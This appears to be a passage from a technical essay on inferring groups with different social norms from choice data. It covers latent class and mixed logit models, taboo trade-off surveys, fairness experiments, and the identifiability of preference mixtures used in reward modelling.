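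The last possibility is the easiest to test, because the analyst can make better offers. The analyst can first check whether more people refuse every offer than chance would produce. Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, show that an ordinary logit can generate answers that appear to depend on a single feature, and that it can be used to predict how often this should happen. In the messages example, 86.5% of group B users refuse both offers, although each would probably accept a benefit of 10.

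A survey can detect inattention by including a choice with an obviously better option. The Dutch transport survey had two such choices. 98% supported the scheme that improved all four features, and 2% supported the one that made all four worse. Random answering therefore can't explain much of the opposition to taboo trade-offs in that sample.

Someone who objects to the survey itself will probably reject every change, so the survey needs some alternatives that don't cross the suspected limit. Brown and colleagues describe Burton and Rigby's study of genetically modified food, which found one class that nearly always chose the status quo and another that strongly opposed modified food. If every alternative had contained modified ingredients, the two classes would have been hard to tell apart. Similarly, the assistant's developers could include offers that involve only the user's calendar.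 A user who refuses those too may be rejecting the assistant altogether.

In records of everyday behaviour, an option that someone never chose may not have been available to them, or they may not have known about it. For example, a user's employer may have blocked access to messages, or the user may never have noticed the setting. To tell these cases from a refusal, the analyst needs a log of what each person could choose and what they saw, which choice data often lack. Developers who try to learn constraints from demonstrations face the same difficulty, because people avoid actions for many reasons.

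Some analysts delete the people whose answers look strange. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, argue that the usual methods for identifying these people are ad hoc, and use four data sets to show how these methods can affect the results. Deletion is especially risky when the aim is to recover norms, because it may remove the people who have a limit.

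Follow-up questions can help identify the reason for a refusal. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) studied travel surveys in which some respondents always chose the option that was best on one feature. These respondents were more likely than those who made trade-offs to say that this feature had been decisive. Their explanations were therefore somewhat informative, although their choices may have shaped what they said, as with stated attitudes.

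Even a sincere personal limit is not necessarily a social norm. To measure norms separately from behaviour, Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, described a situation to one group of people and asked them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers gave participants an incentive to match other people's ratings, so the best strategy was to report what they expected others to say and not their own opinion. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to explain the choices of a different group of people:

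u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

π(a) is the money the person gets from action a, N(a) is the action's rated appropriateness, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about behaving appropriately. The choices came from dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with someone who has no say. Across several versions of the game, participants were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, so the norm in these games had a price and was not an absolute limit.

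Adding such ratings to a latent class model would help explain why a class refuses. The developers could have one group of users rate several reasons for opening messages, such as finding a lost booking or choosing advertisements, and then offer other users the same benefit for each reason. If a class refuses more often as the ratings fall, a norm is a plausible explanation. If it refuses equally often for every reason, the refusals could still reflect an absolute limit, but inattention or a blocked setting would explain them equally well.

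The ratings seem to depend little on who gives them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found that they were stable across people in the roles of dictator, recipient and disinterested third party. But those roles all belonged to the same game, and none of them corresponds to a group with a different norm. In a divided population, the incentive to match others encourages members of a minority to report the majority's view even if they reject it. To recover the minority's norm, researchers would first have to identify its members and then ask them to match each other.

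## What have studies found when they separated people by norm?

To find out which people an average describes, researchers have to fit both a pooled model and a model with separate groups to the same choices. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, using two surveys about Dutch health policy in which people weighed patients' lives against insurance premiums.

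### Lives against insurance premiums

In the first survey, 708 adults each chose 14 times between two health insurance policies. Each policy changed the monthly premium and the number of patients who would die because of inadequate cover. The researchers avoided pairs in which one policy was better on both counts, so the cheaper policy normally meant more deaths.

They split the taboo penalty from Chorus and colleagues' transport study into two. One penalty applies to a policy that raises deaths and lowers the premium, and the other to a policy that raises both but raises the premium by less than the alternative would. They expected people to find the second kind of policy easier to justify to themselves.

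Here are the pooled estimates with and without the penalties:

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on 1,000 more deaths | −0.040 | −0.027 |
| Weight on €1 more premium a month | −0.020 | −0.047 |
| Penalty if the premium falls | not in model | −0.946 |
| Penalty if the premium rises | not in model | −0.431 |
| Euros a month to save 1,000 lives | 1.98 | 0.57 |

Both models give everyone the same weights, so pooling can't explain why the estimated value of 1,000 lives is €1.98 a month in the model without penalties and €0.57 in the model with them. The gap comes from leaving out the penalties. Suppose policy A lowers the premium by €5 and causes 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises the premium by €15 and prevents 10,000. The model with penalties predicts that 60% of people will choose B. Deleting the penalty and keeping the other weights would lower that to 37%.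 When the model is fitted without penalties, people's reluctance to choose A changes the other weights instead. The weight on deaths becomes about 50% larger, and the weight on money falls by more than half. This brings the prediction for B back up to 55%, but it more than triples the apparent price of a life.

Leaving out the penalties raises the estimate of what people would demand only when there are more than roughly 14,000 additional deaths. For smaller increases, it lowers the estimate. To accept 5,000 more deaths, someone would need a premium cut of about €23 a month according to the model with penalties, with €3 for the deaths themselves and €20 for the penalty. The model without penalties gives about €10.

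To see the effect of pooling, we have to keep the penalties in and compare the pooled model with one that has three latent classes:

| | Class 1 (17%) | Class 2 (31%) | Class 3 (52%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euros a month to save 1,000 lives | 0.17 | 2.98 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Euros a month to avoid a taboo trade-off that lowers the premium | 6.84 | 38.29 | 16.91 | 20.26 |
| Euros a month to avoid one that raises it | none | 25.13 | 6.10 | 9.23 |

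The pooled value of €0.57 describes Class 3 fairly well, whose own estimate has a standard error of €0.10, but people in Class 2 would pay five times as much. The average over the three classes is €1.18, about twice the pooled figure. Separating people into three classes also improved the fit far more than adding penalties did. It lowered the BIC by about 2,080 points, while adding the penalties lowered it by 127 in the pooled model and 151 in the three-class model.

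Class 2 clearly minds taboo trade-offs most when the penalty is measured in euros, but least when it is measured against the weight each class gives to deaths. By the second measure, the penalty for lowering the premium is equivalent to 13,000 extra deaths for Class 2 and about 40,000 for each of the other two classes. People in Class 2 seem to care mainly about how many patients die, and relatively less about the act of trading lives for money.

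The "none" for Class 1 also needs some care because Smeele and colleagues fixed a penalty at zero whenever its estimate was positive and statistically significant. They did so because a liking for taboo trade-offs would contradict the theory, and they suggest that such estimates may reflect noise or inattention. They may be right, but under this rule no class could have provided strong evidence against the theory.

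### A penalty that pooling may have hidden

The second survey, with 691 respondents, was about using premiums to make lower-quality donor organs fit for transplant. The policies differed in the number of deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant, and the premium. In each of ten rounds, respondents chose between two policies and then between the one they had chosen and the current policy. A single penalty applied to any policy that was cheaper than an alternative but worse for patients.

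In the pooled model, this penalty was 0.017 with a standard error of 0.048, and it did almost nothing for the fit. An analyst who stopped there might have concluded that nobody minded these trade-offs. The researchers went on to fit four classes:

| | Class 1 (36%) | Class 2 (30%) | Class 3 (19%) | Class 4 (16%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo penalty | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
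| Standard error | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Euros a month to save 100 lives | 0.62 | 2.48 | 0.57 | no usable estimate | 2.93 |

Only Class 4 shows a sizeable penalty in the expected direction, and the evidence for it is weak. The estimate is significant at the 10% level but just misses the usual 5% level. Even if nobody had a penalty, the chance that at least one of the four classes would pass the 10% level is about one in three, or about one in five counting only negative estimates. Adding penalties to the four-class model also improved the fit only at the 10% level, and the study was exploratory and not preregistered. The result justifies another study, but it doesn't establish that 16% of people have a taboo penalty.

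A more secure finding is that Class 4 responded to deaths but not detectably to the premium. Its weight on deaths is about 12 standard errors from zero, while its weight on the premium is indistinguishable from zero and has the wrong sign. People who always pick the policy with fewer deaths, however small the difference, would produce this pattern. They could also produce a negative penalty, because the penalty applies when a cheaper policy has more deaths. Class 4 may therefore have a behavioural limit rather than a fixed penalty that a large enough saving could outweigh.

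This class probably also distorts the pooled value of a life. Its members ignore the premium, which moves the pooled weight on money closer to zero and raises the estimated amount people would pay for everything else. The pooled figure of €2.93 is close to Class 2's €2.48, but it is more than four times what people in Classes 1 and 3, who together make up over half the sample, would pay.

These prices also mean little outside the survey that produced them. Saving 1,000 lives would be worth about €29 a month by the pooled organ estimates and €0.57 by the insurance estimates, a fifty-fold difference, even though the researchers recruited both Dutch samples in the same month. The insurance survey counted deaths in thousands and the organ survey in hundreds, and respondents may have reacted more to the relative size of the numbers than to the actual number of lives.

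### Do the classes have different moral attitudes?

If the classes reflect different norms, their members should also differ in what they say about right and wrong. Smeele and colleagues checked this by adding age, religion and six moral statements to the membership function.

In the insurance survey, people who agreed that there is an obligation to care for the vulnerable were more likely to be in Class 2 than in Class 3. This is consistent with the classes' choices, since Class 2 would pay the most to save lives. But people who thought decisions should consider patients' suffering were more likely to be in Class 2 or Class 1, and Class 1 would pay the least. Of the 12 weights on moral statements, four were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. So the classes seem to differ in attitudes, but not always in the way their choices would suggest.

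The organ survey complicates this further. Agreement about caring for the vulnerable was associated with membership in Class 2, which had no taboo penalty, but not in Class 4, which may have had one. Smeele and colleagues suggest that Class 4 holds stronger sacred values and that these may grow with age. Its members were older than those of Class 1, but not significantly older than those of Class 2. Even when an attitude does match a class, it may share a cause with the choices rather than explain them, as Brown and colleagues warned about attitudes in general.

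### Competing ideals of fairness

It costs survey respondents nothing to favour saving lives. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which people had to give up real money to act on their principles.

Researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about 50 US dollars, to invest in two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. In each game, two students pooled what they had produced, and each proposed how to divide it. Each student was therefore involved in four proposals, one of which was picked at random and took effect.

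The researchers considered three ideals. Suppose one student invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Out of the total of 1,000, the first student's fair share is

- 500 for a strict egalitarian, who divides everything equally
- 800 for a libertarian, who lets people keep what they produced
- 667 for a liberal egalitarian, who divides in proportion to investment because people choose how much to invest but not their rate of return.

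Evidence of which ideals people hold has to come from how offers change with investments and rates of return, because the average fair offer is half the total whatever the mix of ideals. Under the libertarian ideal, the first student should offer 200 and the second 800, which averages 500. Under the liberal egalitarian ideal, they should offer 333 and 667, which also averages 500.

People also keep more than they think is fair. Cappelen and colleagues therefore gave a proposer who keeps y out of a total of X the utility

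V(y) = a × y − f × (y − m)² / (2X)

where m is the proposer's fair share under their ideal, a is the weight on money and f is the weight on fairness. The best choice is to keep m + aX/f, so someone with a small f keeps much more than their fair share. The model has three classes, one for each ideal, and lets f vary continuously between people. It is thus a hybrid of a latent class model and a mixed logit.

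The estimated shares were 43.5% strict egalitarians (standard error 9.0 points), 38.1% liberal egalitarians (8.8) and 18.4% libertarians (6.6). All three ideals seem to be needed, because dropping the libertarian one lowered the log-likelihood by 13 points and dropping either of the others lowered it by about 30. But the estimates are too imprecise to show which kind of egalitarian is more common.

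The shares also depend on the assumption that f has the same distribution whichever ideal people hold. The model needs this assumption because about 35% of participants put so little weight on fairness that their most common choice was to offer nothing, which reveals almost nothing about their ideal. If libertarians were more selfish than egalitarians, for example, the shares would be wrong. The researchers couldn't check this person by person, because each participant made only two proposals and 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the ideals required.

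The study tested whether people simply adopt whichever ideal pays them most at the time. If they did, they could have justified keeping 59% on average when the ideals disagreed, compared with 50% when they agreed. Participants kept 73% when the ideals disagreed and 71% when they agreed, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how common each ideal is beyond Norwegian business students, using a sample of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality due to performance but not luck, was most common in the West, while libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries. According to *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study on AlphaGalileo, participants decided, among other things, whether real workers should receive a bonus for performance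 or by lottery. Most people in countries such as China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by luck, according to the same release. A pooled estimate would therefore depend heavily on which countries the sample came from.

### Types that last and types that predict

Two choices per person are very few. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected 117 choices from each student in Zurich who took part, and repeated the whole exercise three months later. Each time, the student chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, who in some cases had first done something kind or unkind.

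The utility of a division was

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

where w depends on whether the person has less than the partner (is "behind") or more (is "ahead"), and on how the partner has treated them. A person with a positive w will give up w/(1 − w) dollars to give the partner one more. These are the estimates of w from the first session, for the 160 people who attended both sessions and chose consistently enough to analyse:

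| | Strong altruists (41%) | Moderate altruists (47%) | Behindness-averse (12%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When behind | 0.159 | 0.065 | −0.437 | 0.083 |
| When ahead | 0.463 | 0.130 | −0.147 | 0.261 |
| Added after kind treatment | 0.151 | −0.001 | 0.170 | 0.072 |
| Added after unkind treatment | −0.053 | −0.027 | −0.077 | −0.042 |

According to the pooled model, people who are ahead will give up 35 cents to give their partner a dollar. Strong altruists would give up 86 cents, moderate altruists 15 cents, and the third type no detectable amount, so the pooled figure doesn't describe any of the three types. When people are behind, the pooled figure is 9 cents, which is close to the moderate altruists' 7 cents.

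The pooled model still gets the behindness-averse type completely wrong. When behind, people of this type would pay about 30 cents to make their partner a dollar poorer. (The paper's text gives 78 cents, which doesn't follow from its own utility function.) The model treats such choices as random mistakes. Bruhin and colleagues point out that even a small minority can matter a great deal, because people willing to punish unfair offers give selfish people a reason to make fair ones.

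The types were fairly stable. Over the three months, the class shares and the weights for being behind or ahead did not change significantly, although the response to kind treatment was less stable. The estimates changed much more with two or four types than with three, which is one reason the researchers chose three. Of the 160 participants, 76% were the same type both times, compared with about 41% expected by chance, but only 9 of the 19 people in the behindness-averse type stayed in it.

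In each session, nearly every membership probability was close to 0 or 1, but a quarter of people changed type between sessions. A membership probability of 99% therefore measures how clearly someone's choices fit a type in one session, not how likely they are to fit it again.

Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict behaviour in new games. In the trust games, a partner chose between 600 points for each player and trusting the participant with a larger sum. If trusted, the participant could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner with nothing, or give up between 0 and 900 points so that the partner received 900. Personality, cognitive ability and demographics explained 5.9% of the variation in whether participants repaid the trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%. Predictions from a separate set of weights for each person did no better, at 34.3%.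 In games about rewarding and punishing a partner, the corresponding figures were 3.5%, 26.7% and 25.1%.

Impressively, three sets of weights predicted about as well as 160 individual ones. The improvement over personality and demographics is less impressive, because the types' predictions account for the cost of repaying trust, which varied from game to game, while a person's age and personality stayed the same. A pooled model would also have captured the effect of cost, but the researchers don't report how well one would have predicted. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with separating people.

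Some predictions also failed. People of the behindness-averse type were predicted to almost never repay trust, but when the cost was low or moderate they repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists. Both altruistic types punished unkind partners, although their weights implied they never would. Bruhin and colleagues think that how kind or hostile an act seems depends on the game. If so, a norm such as returning a favour may be hard to recover from choices in which the favour was less obvious.

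### Asking people about several norms at once

All these studies infer groups from choices, but a social norm also involves beliefs about what others approve of. Krupka and Weber's rating task measures such beliefs, but because it pays people to match the most common answer, it can hide a minority's norm. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, tested a method that lets people describe several norms at once.

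In a preregistered study, 996 Americans answered questions about seven political issues, including abortion, immigration and gun violence. Half did a version of Krupka and Weber's task, in which they guessed whether each policy was most commonly rated appropriate, inappropriate or neither. The other half did the Norm-Drawing Task, in which they drew as many as nine different views that people might hold on an issue. Each view was a complete set of ratings for the listed policies, and participants estimated how many people out of 100 held it.

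Participants in the Norm-Drawing Task could win a dollar, and their chance of winning depended on how much their answer overlapped with the average of other people's answers. Suppose a participant answers that 60% of people hold view A and 40% hold view B, while the others' average is 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number for each view, 45 + 30 + 0 = 75, so the participant has a 75% chance of winning. Leaving out a minority's view that others would mention lowers the chance of winning, which removes the incentive to report only the majority's norm.

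In the single-norm task, Democrats answering about Democrats and Republicans answering about Republicans reported different norms for all 24 policies. When participants answered about Americans in general, their answers did not separate these norms and were not very informative. The Norm-Drawing Task was more informative with the same question. On immigration, the view that participants thought was most common among Americans resembled the Republican norm, and the second most common resembled the Democratic norm, although the question did not mention parties. Participants thought these two views together covered only 35% of Americans.

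The parties were also divided internally. Democrats were close to a single norm on same-sex relationships and same-sex marriage, as they thought 76% of Democrats considered both appropriate. But on gun violence, Republicans thought that 14% of Republicans found none of the listed policies appropriate and 13% found all of them appropriate. The average of those two views would be "neither", but they thought only 8% of Republicans held that view across the whole list.

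Panizza and colleagues could check the method because they already knew which groups to expect. The method would be more useful where the groups are unknown, but it is also harder to validate there. The task measures what people believe about others, and those beliefs can be wrong. Republicans, for example, personally approved of background checks for gun buyers more than they expected other Republicans to. The participants also made no choices that required them to give something up, so the study can't show whether people act on the norms they described.

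### How often did the average describe anyone?

The tables above give nine pooled estimates from the two Dutch surveys and the Zurich experiment that we can compare with estimates for separate groups, using the insurance model with penalties. We count a pooled estimate as describing a group if it is within two standard errors of that group's own estimate. Six of the nine describe at least one group with about 30% of people or more, including the value of a life in both surveys and the weight that people put on a partner's payoff when they are behind.

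Two of the nine pooled estimates match no group. They are the weight when ahead and the amount people would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off that raises the premium, though the second only narrowly misses the largest class. The remaining estimate, the response to kind treatment, matches only the behindness-averse type, whose own estimate is so imprecise that almost any value would match it. This test favours pooling, because less precise group estimates are easier to match.

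Only one pooled estimate, the small response to unkind treatment, describes every group. The other pooled estimates that fit a large group do not fit a sizeable minority. For example, 31% of insurance respondents would pay about €3 a month to save 1,000 lives, but the pooled estimate is €0.57.

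## When are the recovered groups real?

A latent class model has as many classes as the analyst asks for, whether or not the population contains any groups. So before trusting the classes, we need to know whether we could have detected groups from the data, and what else could have produced the same classes.

### What anonymous choices can reveal

The first of these is a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a model's parameters uniquely. In the messages example, the simplest kind of data cannot identify the groups. If each user gets a single offer, either b = 2 or b = 4, and nobody records who answered, the analyst has only two acceptance rates, which a single logit fits perfectly. A population in which everyone had that logit's weights would produce the same rates. Adding a million users would only make the estimates of those two rates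 more precise, so these data provide no evidence of groups.

Varying the stakes helps the analyst rule out a single logit. If the developers split users evenly between offers of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, no single logit can match all five acceptance rates. The best one predicts 51.7% acceptance at b = 2, for example, when the true rate is 57.8%. With about 1,600 users, the analyst would have an 80% chance of rejecting the single logit at the 5% significance level. With a narrower range of offers (2, 3, 4 and 5), the best single logit comes within one percentage point of every rate, and the analyst would need about 90,000 users for the same chance of rejecting it.

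Recording two choices per user is far more efficient. The pooled model predicts that 12.0% of users refuse both b = 2 and b = 4, but 26.3% do. With a gap this large, about 20 users are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a user's two answers are related.

Anonymous acceptance rates are evidence of groups only if we assume that the noise in people's choices follows a logistic distribution. If the noise had two peaks, people who all had the same weights could produce the same rates as separate groups. Repeated choices show directly that the same people keep refusing, although habit could also explain the refusals.

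Known characteristics can help when choices are anonymous. If 20% of younger users and 45% of older ones belong to group B, the two age groups are different mixes of the same classes. This helps only if age affects which class people belong to but not what members of a class want. Without that assumption, a separate logit for each age group would fit the rates at b = 2 and b = 4 perfectly, so the analyst still couldn't tell whether the classes were real.

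### Groups in pairwise comparisons

If the annotators whose comparisons train a reward model fall into groups, each with its own scores for the responses, the overall win rates come from a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Zhao and Xia (2019) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that pairwise comparisons with no record of who made them do not always identify such a mixture, even with two groups.

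Their proof constructs a counterexample. For pairs, it amounts to assuming everyone is indifferent between all the options except one. The only informative number is then how often that one option wins. If it wins 60% of the time, there might be two equal groups that choose it 90% and 30% of the time, two that choose it 70% and 50% of the time, or no groups at all.

Pairwise win rates can fail to reveal even strong disagreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, describe a case in which two different populations have the same win rates, with every pair of options splitting 50–50. In one, half the people love options 1 and 2 and the other half hate both. In the other, half love option 1 and hate option 2, while the other half feel the opposite. In both populations, feelings are equally strong on each side and everyone is indifferent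 among the remaining options.

Zhang and colleagues proved that such cases are exceptional. When the data cover every pair among at least five options, the win rates identify a two-group mixture for almost all parameter values. (Swapping the names of the groups doesn't count as a different answer.) Four options are too few because they give only 6 win rates, while a two-group mixture has 7 unknowns: three relative scores for each group and one class share. Five options give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns.

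Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the win rates as polynomial equations and used algebra software to check one particular set of scores for five options. Only the true mixture and its relabelled copy solved the equations. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all other sets of scores, and further options can then be added one at a time.

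"Almost all" means that scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would never land exactly on an exception. But they can land close to one, and then very different mixtures produce nearly the same win rates. The theorem covers only two groups and assumes that the analyst knows every win rate exactly. It doesn't establish how many comparisons would be needed in practice. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, say the theorem filled a long-standing gap but that many others remain.

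### Why rankings help

A single comparison can't show which opinions go together. *MoPLEx* (2026) illustrates this with four responses, A, B, C and D. Suppose half of annotators in one population rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. In both populations, half prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but only in the first are these the same people. Rankings of only three of the responses can't distinguish the two populations. In the paper's simulations, using pairs alone did no better than random guessing when there were three or four groups.

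Zhao and Xia worked out which richer data are enough. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of logit choices: the favourite from the full set, then the favourite from what remains, and so on. With two groups and at least four options, any of the following identifies the mixture without exceptions:

- each person's top three options, in order
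- the top two from some people and pairwise comparisons from others
- favourites from sets of two, three and four options
- complete rankings of sets of four.

Favourites are enough, even though each person makes only one choice, because comparing sets of different sizes reveals second choices. Suppose 35% of people pick option 2 from a set of options 2, 3 and 4, and 20% pick it when option 1 is added. The other 15% must rank option 1 first and option 2 second. This inference relies on the Plackett–Luce assumption that adding an option doesn't change people's preferences among the rest.

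Even complete rankings can't always identify the groups if there are too few options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that k groups can be identified in every case only if there are at least 2k options, so three groups need at least six.

If the data record who made each comparison, the analyst can group people before fitting a choice model. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, score each option for each user as the number of times the user picked it minus the number of times they rejected it. They then group users with similar scores and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group. These scores are much less noisy than the raw comparisons, and grouping users by the raw comparisons worked poorly in their experiments.

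When there are about as many users as options, each user has to make roughly r² comparisons for r groups, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of options. The formal bound includes constants in the hundreds, so it shows how the requirement grows but is not a guide to how much data to collect. Wu and colleagues also proved that a group's estimated scores stay close to the true scores when the group contains a few misplaced users.

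### Identifying a continuous spread

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves a more general result for random-parameter models. Choice data can determine the whole distribution of utility weights without the analyst having to assume a particular shape, such as a normal distribution. The features of the options need to vary only within a small range.

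However, the proof assumes logit noise and features that vary continuously, and it concerns the weights on those features. In the messages example, w is a fixed loss that applies whenever the assistant opens a user's messages, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. The developers could address this by varying how many messages the assistant opens and estimating a weight per message.

A small range is enough in theory because averages of logit curves are so smooth that a short stretch of one determines the rest. This may help little in practice, as the narrow-range example with its 90,000 users shows.

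### People who choose less consistently

Even when the data identify the model, its classes may not differ in their norms. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that when factors outside the model drive someone's choices, all of that person's estimated weights are small. Someone who chooses inconsistently can therefore look like someone who objects only mildly.

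Here are three hypothetical users. The first two have the same threshold, a benefit of 6, but the second chooses much less consistently. The third has a lower threshold of 4.6.

| | Consistent, threshold 6 | Inconsistent, threshold 6 | Consistent, threshold 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit weight | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| w | 6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Accepts at b = 2 | 2% | 23% | 7% |
| Accepts at b = 4 | 12% | 35% | 35% |
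| Accepts at b = 8 | 88% | 65% | 97% |

An analyst comparing only the values of w would conclude that the second user barely minds, and one who saw only the offer of 4 couldn't tell the second user from the third. Dividing w by the benefit weight gives the right thresholds, but estimating the benefit weight well requires offers on both sides of the threshold, which is rarely possible for someone with a behavioural limit.

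The ratio also doesn't explain why someone's weights are small. Hess and Train conclude that no model in common use, including latent class models and mixed logit, can separate differences in consistency from other reasons why people's weights rise and fall together. Hess and Rose had already made this point in 2012.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of the apparent variation in preferences is really variation in how randomly people choose, and tests a model with a separate parameter for this randomness on ten data sets. Hess and Train reply that this parameter absorbs any correlation between the weights, whatever its cause. Five weights have ten correlations, which the model in its usual form represents with one number. The model's better fit is therefore weak evidence that people differ in how consistently they choose.

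Asking the same question twice helps the analyst distinguish random noise from a stable reason that the model leaves out, such as a confidential job. If the second user's noise is drawn independently each time, they will give different answers to two identical offers of b = 4 about 46% of the time. If they have a stable reason, they will usually repeat their answer.

### A smooth spread cut into classes

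Latent classes can also appear in a population that has no groups. Suppose w is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and everyone gives the benefit a weight of 1. The developers make each user three offers, with b = 2, 4 and 6. About 17.7% of users accept none, 32.3% accept one, 32.3% accept two and 17.7% accept all three.

A model with two equal classes, with w values of 2.3 and 5.7, predicts exactly the same percentages and also matches how often users accept each combination of offers. This is because everyone weights the benefit equally, so the number of offers a user accepts contains all the information their choices give about w, and two classes are flexible enough to match how often each total occurs. The model is still wrong, because it puts nobody between 3 and 5, where 38% of users are, but no amount of data from these three offers could reveal the mistake.

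More offers would rule out these two classes, but with four or five offers, three classes can exactly match any smooth spread of w. Bauer and Curran warned of a similar problem in 2003, showing that a single population with a skewed distribution can look like several classes in models that sort people by how they change over time.

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe how to avoid the mistake by reading such classes as points that approximate a continuous curve, with each class's share giving the curve's height at that point. Researchers often want to treat the classes as literal groups instead. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* similarly criticises applied researchers for using the same fit statistics to approximate a curve and to identify groups, and so giving meaning to spurious classes.

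Held-out choices can't settle the matter here, because the two models make the same predictions for these offers. They can show that people differ, but not that people form groups. A better check is to simulate a population without groups:

1. Fit a mixed logit with a smooth distribution of weights to the real data.
2. Use it to generate a few hundred artificial data sets, with the same number of people and the same offers as the real one.
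3. Fit latent class models to each artificial data set and record how many classes the BIC selects.

If the BIC usually selects as many classes as it did for the real data, those classes are not evidence of groups. If it rarely does, a smooth spread of that shape is an unlikely explanation, although one of another shape might still explain the classes.

### Local optima and extra classes

The software may also miss the best-fitting classes, because EM can stop short of the highest peak in the likelihood. Fang and colleagues leave mixtures out of their review of estimation theory because the methods for them are mostly empirical. Starting EM from several random points reduces the risk, but a small number of starts can easily fail. If each start has a one in ten chance of reaching the highest peak, 15 starts will all miss it about 21% of the time, and 50 starts will all miss it about 0.5% of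 the time.

Even the solution with the highest likelihood may have the wrong classes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers chose each group's scores, generated comparisons from them and checked whether their algorithm recovered the scores. It did in most settings, but it failed when there were many groups with highly correlated scores, and when noise dominated the comparisons. The first failure is a particular concern for norms, since people in one society may agree about most things and differ only over a few limits.

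An analyst can run the same test on a study's own results by simulating new data from the estimated classes and fitting the model again. If the procedure often misses a class that was used to generate the data, its results on the real data are weak evidence about which groups exist.

In large samples, the BIC can support extra classes even when the true spread is smooth, because each extra class approximates that spread slightly better. The improvement in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of people, but the BIC's penalty grows only with its logarithm. For example, suppose an extra class adds eight parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.02 per person. With 500 people, the gain is 10, which is less than the 24.9 needed to improve the BIC. With 2,000 people from the same population, the gain is 40, which is more than the 30.4 needed.

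The analyst can test an extra class on held-out data by fitting models with and without it to, say, 80% of the people, then calculating how probable each model makes the complete answers of the rest. If the class only fits quirks of the original sample, it will make these predictions worse. Even a class that improves them slightly may only be helping to approximate a continuous distribution of preferences, so the analyst should also check whether it changes any conclusion that matters.

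### Classes that rest on a few people

Small classes are especially likely to be products of chance. Imagine 200 identical users who accept any offer half the time. After ten offers each, about 11 will have accepted no more than two. An analyst who sorted these users into a class of "refusers" would find that they accepted 18% of offers, but they would accept about half of the next ten.

A latent class model allows for some of this luck because it gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. But it still uses the same choices to form the classes and to estimate what their members want. Wu and colleagues avoid this by randomly dividing the comparisons into two largely separate samples, one for sorting the users and the other for estimating each group's scores. In the example, the scores from the second sample would show that the refusers were ordinary users.

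Splitting the people instead of the choices tests whether a class depends on a few individuals. The analyst fits the model separately to two random halves of the sample and checks whether classes with similar weights and shares appear in both. Both halves answered the same questions, however, so a class that comes from a confusing question will appear in each.

Only retesting the same people can show whether they stay in the same type. In Bruhin and colleagues' study, the behindness-averse type kept its share of the sample even though about half of its members left it. Splitting the sample would not have revealed this, because it can show that a type recurs in the population but not that the same people belong to it from one month to the next.

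### What a 15% class in a sample of 100 can support

Suppose the developers make ten offers to each of 100 users and use the BIC to select a model, and one class in that model has a 15% share, or about 15 people, and refuses almost everything.

The BIC is weaker evidence for the class than it may seem. If the class adds three parameters (a benefit weight, a constant and a share), the log-likelihood has to rise by only 6.9 to improve the BIC. If that rise comes entirely from the 15 people, the class needs to make each person's answers about 1.6 times as probable. A smooth spread of objections could easily produce the same rise.

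The share itself is imprecise. Even if the developers knew who belonged to the class, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 23%. Uncertainty about membership widens the interval. In Cappelen and colleagues' study of 96 students, the estimated libertarian share was 18.4%, with a standard error of 6.6 points. The standard error would have been 4.0 points if the researchers had known each student's ideal. With a similar loss of precision, the interval here would run from about 3% to 27%.

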